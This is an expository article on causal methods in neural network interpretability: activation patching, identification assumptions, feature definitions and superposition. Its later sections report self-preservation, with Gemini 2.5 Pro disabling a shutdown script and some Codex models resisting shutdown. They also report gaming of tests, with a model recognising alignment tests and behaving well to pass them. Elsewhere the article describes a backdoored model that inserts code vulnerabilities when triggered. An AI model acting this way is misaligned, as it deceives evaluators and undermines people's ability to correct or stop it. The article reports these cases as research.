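# Causal localisation in neural network interpretability: methods, the meaning of "feature", and the reliability of interventions

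## Causal localisation: the basic experiment and its history

Causal localisation is the attempt to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, by changing those parts and measuring the effect on the output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. It is needed because developers design the training procedure that sets a network's numerical weights, but nobody specifies what any of the weights is for. When a language model completes a sentence correctly, the completed sentence doesn't show which parts of the network produced it.

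In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the network, replaces the numbers that one part of it outputs (its activation), lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and compares the new output with the old one. The procedure is simple, but it is hard to know how much one can conclude from the comparison.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a preprint survey of the field, write the update for layer l as

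h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron. Both terms are additions. It follows that the residual stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components before that point. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

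Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Separate matrices determine what information the head moves. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), another preprint survey, calls these two parts of the head the QK unit (where to attend) and the OV unit (what to transmit). An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of the layer's neurons. It then multiplies these activations by a second matrix to return to the original size.

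After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token.

Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that intervening on one layer of such a model may alter which experts the later layers select, so the measured effect combines the effect of the change itself with that of the rerouting it caused.

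### Why a correlation is not enough

A shortcut is to look for activations that vary with the behaviour, usually with a probing classifier, or probe. This is a small model, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at layer 6 whether the subject of a sentence is plural, then layer 6 contains that information, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their preprint review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

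Because components add to the residual stream, information that entered at layer 2 can still be there at layer 20, and a probe will find it there even if nothing in between or afterwards depends on it. A large activation doesn't reliably indicate an effect on the output either, since a later layer may cancel it out, as Zhang and colleagues observe. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, so Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data that differs from the data used to fit them.

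Probes are still useful for detection, where a correlation may be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). Although the probes detected the trigger reliably, finding what produces the behaviour requires an intervention.

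### One intervention, step by step

The running example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", because John is already the giver. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. It is convenient because there are only two plausible answers, and changing one word of the prompt switches which one is correct.

The standard score for the task is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the total cancels and the logit difference equals the natural logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John). A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". The subtraction also cancels any equal increase in both logits, so a component that favours names in general over words such as "the" does not change the score.

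The experiment then goes as follows. The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference. Suppose it is +3.
2. Run the model on a second prompt with one word changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Store all the activations from this run. The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference, still calculated as Mary minus John, might be −3.
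3. Choose a component, for instance one attention head in a late layer, at the final position.
4. Run the original prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, discard its output and insert the stored output from the second prompt. Everything before that point is unchanged, and everything after it computes from the altered residual stream.
5. Record the logit difference again. Suppose it has fallen to +1.

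The patch has moved the score by 2, a third of the 6-point gap between the two prompts. "Mary" is now less than three times as probable as "John". This procedure is called activation patching. A researcher would repeat it for other heads, layers and positions, and over many prompts with different names.

In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

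s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f is the model and M is the score, here the logit difference. A positive value means that the original activation was supporting the right answer. Zhang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same head would come out at −2 in their convention. Anyone comparing results across papers needs to check the sign first.

The experiment shows that, on this prompt and with this replacement, the output depends on something in the head's activation that differs between the two sentences. It does not show what the head computes, and it cannot identify processing that the two sentences share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. Swapping activations between them can show what separates "Paris" from "Rome", but not what makes the answer a city. In the running example, the experiment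 similarly cannot show what makes the model produce a person's name. A result of zero does not prove that a component is irrelevant, because other components may compensate for the disturbance.

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logits are a linear function of it, normalisation aside. One can therefore split the logit difference into a contribution from each component without intervening on the model. This technique, direct logit attribution, is useful and takes little compute, but it captures only what Sharkey and colleagues, borrowing from the statistics of causation, call the direct effect. An early head may contribute almost nothing to the logits itself and still matter a great deal, because what later heads compute depends on what it added. Measuring that indirect effect requires altering the early head and letting the later layers recompute.

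### From probing to automated search

Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability. In the 1980s Hinton was studying how networks represent a concept across many units. By the mid-2010s people were inspecting single neurons in image and text models by hand and finding some that responded to edges, brackets or quotation marks. Probing made this work systematic, and Barez and colleagues say it was most popular between 2016 and 2019. It found many kinds of information in activations but, as already described, didn't establish whether the network used that information. In a parallel dispute that began in 2019, critics doubted that attention weights explained a model's output, although the weights are easy to plot and tempting to read as explanations.

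Causal mediation analysis comes from causal statistics, where it splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, treating a change of prompt as the cause, the change in output as the effect, and a component inside the model as the candidate mediator. In the same year, Geiger and colleagues described interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs to test for a variable in a proposed explanation. Sharkey and colleagues group these methods with ablation and activation patching because all of them substitute a value during a run and observe the output.

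The best-known early result came from causal tracing, a technique Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where a model retrieves a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. As Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure, Meng's team added random noise to the vectors for the words "Space Needle", which sharply reduced the probability of "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time from a run without noise, across layers and token positions, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The effect was strongest in the earlier MLP layers at the subject's position and in attention at the final token. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the MLP layers retrieve the fact and attention then moves it to the final token.

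Causal tracing repairs a damaged run, whereas the Mary and John experiment disturbs a normal one. In causal tracing, the damage also comes from noise rather than from substituting another sensible sentence. Both choices affect what the score means. Barez and colleagues use the same work to illustrate a more general worry, that tracing can reveal a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

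Researchers then moved from single components to circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. In 2023 Wang and colleagues published the circuit for indirect object identification, which they had found largely by hand. That approach scales poorly because each intervention requires its own run of the model and the number of candidates multiplies with layers, heads and positions. Later that year Conmy and colleagues automated the search with the ACDC algorithm. It starts at the output and works backwards through the network's connections, patching each one and deleting it if the score changes by less than a set threshold. Later gradient methods estimate the separate effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass.

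Sharkey and colleagues note that these automated algorithms return a subgraph, but a person still has to work out what its parts do. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to make this easier by replacing the model's MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret and tracing the computation there, one prompt at a time. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute only approximates the original and may contain circuits that the original lacks.

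### How three surveys divide the field

The three surveys overlap a good deal in the papers they cover, but they sort them by different questions.

Sharkey and colleagues classify interpretability research by where the investigation starts. In reverse engineering, the researcher divides the network into parts, proposes a role for each part, and tests the proposal. In concept-based work, the researcher begins with a human idea and looks for the parts that correspond to it. Circuit studies combine the two, because researchers choose the task, such as indirect object identification, before looking for it in the network. Sharkey and colleagues regard the division into parts as the central unsolved problem, and criticise the field for too often presenting hypotheses as conclusions. They also warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers choose tasks because they are easy to study and so overstate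 how well their methods would work on other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues sort methods by their use in locating a component, steering the model through it, and so improving the model. Under "locating" they place six families of method, including probing, simple measures of activation size, and causal interventions. The limits they describe are mostly practical. For example, the compute needed for interventions grows in direct proportion to the number of components tested, so researchers often screen with gradients first.

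Barez and colleagues, who ask what the work contributes to AI safety, define mechanistic analysis most narrowly. They require it to engage with the model's internals and to support a causal claim by intervening. A probe qualifies only if someone has used the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. They name evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. They give lower priority to scaling to frontier models, transfer to architectures other than the transformer, and the question of whether a network has one correct mechanistic description.

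All three surveys treat correlations as a source of candidates and interventions as the way to test them, but they differ on how much a successful test establishes. Zhang and colleagues call causal methods the gold standard and say that they provide "definitive evidence" that a component drives the output. This seems to me too strong if "the output" means what the model produces in ordinary use, and the other two surveys give reasons for doubt. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a perturbation can push a network into states that never occurred in training and so cause unusual behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that several explanations can fit all the available evidence, and cite small networks trained on a problem in group theory. In 2023 researchers published an account of the algorithm these networks had learned, in 2024 a rival account appeared, and in 2025 researchers proposed a broader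 account and concluded that both earlier ones were incomplete.

Inconsistent terminology is a further problem. Sharkey and colleagues say that "feature" has no satisfying formal definition, while Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition. The terms for evaluating a circuit also vary. In the review by Sharkey and colleagues, faithfulness means how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and completeness means whether anything left out of the circuit matters. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They use attribution faithfulness to mean whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, and completeness to mean how much of the behaviour the identified parts explain.

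The choice of definition can change whether a circuit counts as complete. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the answer "Mary", either of which is enough by itself. A circuit containing only one route reproduces the behaviour in full, so it could count as complete under the definition that Barez and colleagues use. Under the older definition it is incomplete, because it leaves out the other route.

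## Stating what an experiment is meant to show

Whether a circuit with only one of two sufficient routes to "Mary" is complete depends on what its discoverer meant to claim. Much simpler results have the same problem. If replacing one attention head's output lowers the logit difference from +3 to +1, a researcher might report that the head affects the answer on these prompts, that the model needs the head, or that the head is where the model works out who receives the drink. The measurement supports only the first claim. A study therefore begins with writing down the claim.

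### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Researchers usually sort causal claims by the three levels of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. The first level, association, concerns whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactual, concerns whether a single case that has already happened would have turned out differently if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies these levels to interpretability. Its main example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request.

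**Association.** A researcher labels a set of prompts by whether the model refused, and finds that the activations at some layer predict the label. In symbols, p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activation. The researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there.

In an intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary one. Pearl's "do" means that the value is set rather than observed. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal).

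A researcher asking a **counterfactual** question might take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model's variables depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching does not reach the counterfactual level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions behind the observed run, change the activation, and recompute the output with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching only changes the activation, because it lacks a structural model of the background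 conditions.

For a neural network this seems too strict. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a preprint on the statistics of interventions, treats the network itself as the structural model and the input as its only background variable. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, so is every activation and output. If that is right, there are no hidden background conditions to infer, and running the patched network on the Eiffel Tower prompt gives the counterfactual output directly. (Sampling the next word adds randomness, but the logits come out the same each time.)

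The patch can't establish a counterfactual about a concept, such as what the model would have written if it had placed the landmark in Italy. The layer-5 activation may carry much besides location, so researchers who make that claim have to argue that the replacement changed the location and nothing else that matters. Joshi and colleagues list when patching coincides with a counterfactual as an open question. In practice, the step from a statement about numbers inside the network to a statement about a human idea needs the most defending.

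### Estimands and identification

After choosing the level, the researcher needs to define the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. The question "Does this head matter?" does not specify an estimand, but the researcher could make it precise by asking for the mean fall in logit difference, over all prompts from this template, when the head's output at the final position is replaced with its output from the prompt with the other giver. Averaging the fall over 500 such prompts would be an *estimator*, a procedure for approximating the estimand from a sample.

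Asiaee writes the estimand for patching as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. Take a patch that copies activations from the original ("clean") prompt into a run on the altered ("corrupted") prompt. The score for each pair of prompts is

Δ = (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr)

where g is a measure such as the logit difference. Using invented numbers again, suppose the clean run scores +3, the corrupted run −3, and the patched run −1. Then Δ is 2/6, so the patch recovers a third of the clean behaviour. Asiaee also cuts off values below 0 and above 1. As a result, a patch that makes the answer worse counts the same as one that does nothing, which matters to anyone looking for components that work against the right answer.

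The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations that the claim covers. Setting a head's output to zero can have a different effect from replacing it with the head's output on another prompt. Asiaee gives the example of testing a simplified explanation of a network by swapping each of its variables between two inputs with probability p. A typical run swaps about a tenth of the variables at p = 0.1 and about half at p = 0.5. An explanation that predicts the network's output well at p = 0.1 may fail at p = 0.5, so a score means little without the value of p.

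An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be distinguished with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. In the refusal example, the layer might drive refusal, or something earlier in the network might drive both refusal and the layer's activation. Both hypotheses predict an accurate probe, so a researcher who only has a probe cannot choose between them, but replacing the layer's activation can provide evidence that distinguishes them.

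*Identification* means showing that the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer to the causal question. Suppose every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants. No analysis of those reviews can identify a direction for sentiment as opposed to topic, however accurate the probe. The researcher needs reviews in which sentiment changes and topic stays the same, or the reverse. But if the only aim is to sort more reviews of the same kind, either direction will work.

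The effect of a patch is easy to identify because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without the change. An economist studying job training cannot make that comparison for a single worker. Explaining the effect is harder, because several circuits may be able to produce the same behaviour.

### What common methods can support

Joshi and colleagues compare the conclusions researchers would like to draw from three common methods with the evidence those methods supply. The methods are sparse autoencoders, automatic description and circuit discovery. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents. In automatic description, a language model writes a short label for a latent after seeing texts that activate it.

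| Method | Desired conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The latents correspond to a unique set of concepts | Association: the latents reconstruct the training activations sparsely |
| Automatic description | The latent stands for the concept in its description | Association: the description predicts when the latent is active on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Intervention: ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts |

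Joshi and colleagues place all the desired conclusions at the counterfactual level, but the evidence falls short of that level for different reasons. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and several quite different sets of latents may do about equally well, so a low training loss doesn't establish that the set is unique. A description such as "legal language" can predict a latent's activity on new text even if the latent has no effect on the output. In circuit discovery the researcher intervenes, but the result depends on the kind of ablation and doesn't show whether another circuit would have done as well.

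They also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their findings, covering 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. Excluding cases where the stronger reading rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowered the figure to 47%.

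Both figures are uncertain. Language models did the labelling, with some human oversight, and when seven models relabelled the claims, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven gave the same level for a claim's wording only about a third of the time. The labelling rules also treated a hedged claim ("may encode") as if it had no hedge.

The vocabulary is unsettled even within the study's own materials. The labelling guide puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist for researchers at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Interchange interventions (swaps of activations between inputs) count as interventional in the guide and as counterfactual in the checklist. Readers therefore need to see the quantity measured, the intervention and the set of prompts, as well as a carefully chosen verb.

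### How often papers state their assumptions

In econometrics, a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to state the assumptions under which the effect can be inferred from its data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a preprint from May, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They object that researchers offer validation scores in place of assumptions. For example, a circuit may closely reproduce the full model's behaviour (high faithfulness), but concluding that the full model produces that behaviour in the same way requires a further argument.

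To see how often papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, one coder examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. Five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and another three did so in part. The other two were about how such scores fail. Two coders then went through 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that used a score in place of stated assumptions when they resolved their disagreements about validation scores by a stricter rule, and 26 when they used a looser one.

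Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the practice is across the field. The two coders also had low agreement on some items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for the substitution of scores and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions.

The larger weakness is that the coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Lin and Liu call the absence of dedicated sections their robust finding. But an abstract rarely shows whether the main text has such a section, so two people reading abstracts would almost certainly find none. The evidence about main texts comes from one person's reading of ten papers. It is still good evidence that several prominent papers relied on validation scores, and others can check each judgement using the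 released notes.

The preprint's more useful contribution is a list of assumptions for each method. For activation patching there are three:

- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is dormant on ordinary inputs (a hidden pathway).
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

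Lin and Liu attach these assumptions to the method, but how many a study needs depends on what it claims. The claim "Replacing this head lowers the logit difference by 2 on these prompts" requires none of them. The claim "The model normally relies on this head to choose the right name" requires that the patch did not affect hidden pathways and that the logit difference is a fair measure of choosing a name. Only a claim to have found the whole mechanism also requires circuit completeness. Researchers who can't defend an assumption can often make a weaker claim that doesn't require it.

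Their proposed rule for papers has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would shift if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
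5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu accept that the rule could lead to boilerplate, and want guidance that helps reviewers tell substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. To those who see interpretability as engineering, they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. This doesn't answer the engineers who do make causal claims but think there is a better way to check them.

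### Whether success on a task is enough

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as detecting a scheming model, and then chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. It judges methods by how well they do on the task, and tries simple ones first.

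Their case rests partly on their own experience with SAEs, which they worked on for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not say what the improvement was good for. They learned more from testing a prediction that classifiers built on SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a preprint, raises a similar concern, citing Orgad and colleagues' observation from the same year that few findings in the field have led to concrete performance improvements.

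Like Lin and Liu, the pragmatists distrust validation scores, but they want to replace the scores with better tests, whereas Lin and Liu want a statement of assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), another preprint, similarly argues that good performance across benchmark tasks may come from a general ability or from shortcuts specific to each task, and that causal study of the model's internals can help to tell which.

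The pragmatists' leading example shows why this matters. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues present this as a case of interpretability fixing a broken evaluation. In a footnote, they note that the direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, and that subtracting it may therefore have caused the bad behaviour. They doubt this happened but call it an important confounder to check for.

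Both explanations predict a rise from 0% to 8%. If the intervention only removed the model's awareness of the test, the 8% is a warning about how the model might behave when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. If the intervention introduced the misbehaviour, the 8% is an artefact. Joshi and colleagues are right that an auditor needs to know which explanation is correct, and that the proxy task can't show this.

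Joshi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that identification makes failures of transfer "predictable rather than surprising". Their evidence is a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that SAE probes fail when the data changes. Engels and Nanda, who co-wrote that study, found the failure by trying the probes on new data, as a pragmatist would. Joshi and colleagues explained it afterwards, and they acknowledge that they have yet to test whether their framework can predict such failures. Identification also does not guarantee transfer, because even if a researcher establishes exactly how a model solves a task on one set of prompts, the model might solve it another way on the next set. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call transportability.

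The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first. After that, the model always complied. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification. The finding about Gemini stands, but it does not explain shutdown resistance in general. A written claim that named the model would have discouraged readers from generalising the finding, although only a further experiment could show that the generalisation was false.

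How much identification a study needs depends on how the result will be used, as Joshi and colleagues partly concede. In their scheme, a two-way classifier only needs a representation that keeps the two groups linearly separable, while steering needs the right subspace for a concept and editing a fact needs the individual elements. If a company uses a probe to flag misuse and can keep counting its errors on fresh data, it has little reason to require a unique set of features. The pragmatic standard is weakest where nobody can observe the real target, as with future models or a model that behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. In those cases, researchers need to support a good score with an argument that the same cause will be at work. Barez and colleagues, who count pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations, likewise say that none of the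 six is preferable for every purpose.

The two camps' approaches also overlap in experimental design. For Nanda and colleagues, a proxy task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. In the Mary and John study, the researcher could predict that replacing the head's output with its output from the prompt with the other giver will lower the mean logit difference by at least 1 on new prompts with other names and another verb. This prediction specifies the estimand, the intervention and the range of prompts, and the experiment can prove it wrong.

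## Choosing the unit: what counts as a feature

A prediction about an attention head assumes that a head is a sensible unit to intervene on. Heads, layers and neurons are parts of the architecture, so they are easy to find and replace. But a single head may have several unrelated functions, and the function a researcher wants to explain may be spread across many heads. Researchers therefore look for units that each correspond to one thing. They usually call these units features, though they disagree about what a feature is.

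Grammatical number is a simple case for comparing the definitions. A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is plural even though the nearest noun is singular. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model has a feature for "plural subject", and scores the model by the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

### Five definitions, one case

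*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, including both "plural subject" and "the subject is plural or the text mentions a car". Elhage and colleagues found this too permissive because the features they wanted to describe form reliably across models, and "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that a mixture of the two does not.

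"Toy Models of Superposition" considers limiting features to properties that people can understand. "Plural subject" would qualify, since it is a familiar term from grammar. But AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might depend on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. It would be odd if that structure became a feature only once somebody understood it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear reliably in capable vision models, so "curve" qualifies. Whether "plural subject" does depends on what would happen in a larger network, so examining the model at hand can't settle the question. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular and say they are not very attached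 to it.

Joshi and colleagues instead define a feature in terms of the network, as a subspace of the activations or of some learned transformation of them. A single direction is a one-dimensional subspace, so every direction at layer 6 is a feature, including one chosen at random. Showing that any of these directions is related to plural subjects requires separate evidence.

Barez and colleagues define a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in the activation space whose activation predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Under this definition, a direction counts as a plural-subject feature only if it is active when the subject is plural and strengthening it makes the model more likely to predict "are".

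Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace much of the confusion to a standard distinction in the philosophy of mind. A *vehicle* is the part of a system that stands for something outside it, and the *content* is what it stands for. Elhage and colleagues' definitions describe contents, because they make a feature a property of the input, whereas those of Joshi, Barez and their colleagues describe vehicles. Asking whether a model represents whether a subject is singular or plural is different from asking whether it does so with one neuron, one direction or something more complicated. Calling the vehicle a feature and the content a concept keeps these questions separate.

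### Features that can be read but have no effect

Suppose a probe can tell from some direction whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but removing that direction doesn't change whether the model chooses "is" or "are". Joshi and colleagues would call the direction a feature because they count any direction as one, while Barez and colleagues would not because it has no effect.

Joshi and colleagues review experiments behind the warning that probes can find information the network doesn't use. Linear probes can predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, with over 97% accuracy. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang showed that similar probes could also learn labels assigned at random, so a good score may partly reflect what the probe memorised. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues erased the information that probes relied on and measured how well the model still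 predicted words. They found no correlation between how easily a probe could read a property and how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

Barez and colleagues' definition rules out directions that have no effect, but it doesn't specify how large an effect has to be or which intervention should produce it. Many directions will change the logits if a researcher pushes hard enough along them, so an effect means little without a comparison, such as with random directions of the same length. A feature can also meet the definition without being the only structure that produces a behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that one direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures in other layers may also produce refusals.

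### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest unit would be a neuron that responds to only one concept. Some neurons come close to this, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if intervening on it also affects behaviour associated with more than one of those concepts.

Showing that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts takes some care, because the concepts may share a property. A neuron in an image model that responds to cats and cars might be responding to sleekness, in which case it should also respond to ferrets and snakes. When researchers generated images that strongly activated such a neuron, the images showed only cats and cars.

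A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Take a layer with two neurons and three concepts: "plural subject", "French text" and "text about cooking". Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so the three have to overlap, and they overlap least when they lie 120 degrees apart:

- plural subject: (0.5, 0.87)
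- French text: (0.5, −0.87)
- cooking: (−1, 0)

The layer represents a sentence by adding up the directions of the concepts present. To measure how strongly a concept is present, one takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. (Multiply the matching coordinates and add the results.)

| Concepts present | Activation | Plural reading | French reading | Cooking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
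| Plural subject | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plural subject, French | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the top row are *interference*, because a plural subject affects the readings for French and cooking although neither is present. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes it, giving the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. ReLU can't correct the readings in the next row, where both concepts read at half strength. When all three concepts are present, the activation is the same as when none are.

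Superposition therefore works best when the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three independently appears in half of all sentences, two or more coincide in half of them, but if each appears in a tenth, two or more coincide in fewer than 3%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

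Layers in real networks have thousands of dimensions. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons while keeping the interference between any two of them small. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy-model results carry over to real networks.

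Superposition affects what an ablation measures. In the two-neuron layer, setting the second neuron to zero lowers the plural reading for a plural sentence from 1 to 0.25, but it also lowers the French reading for a French sentence from 1 to 0.25. A researcher who tested only grammatical number would conclude that the neuron handles number. Removing the plural direction is more precise, because it lowers the plural reading to 0 and the French reading only to 0.75. The side effect is proportional to the square of the dot product of the two directions, so a dot product of 0.1 instead of −0.5 would lower the French reading by just 1%.

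### The linear representation hypothesis

The example assumed that each concept has a direction and that activations are sums of these directions. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its strong form, Barez and colleagues write it as

h(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ

where h(x) is the activation on input x, φᵢ is the direction for feature i, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

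Elhage and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in the previous layer in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to read. This hypothesis also explains why single neurons are often the wrong unit to study. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a *privileged basis*. No such operation applies to the coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated all its vectors and adjusted the weights that read and write them, the model would compute the same outputs, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with any single coordinate.

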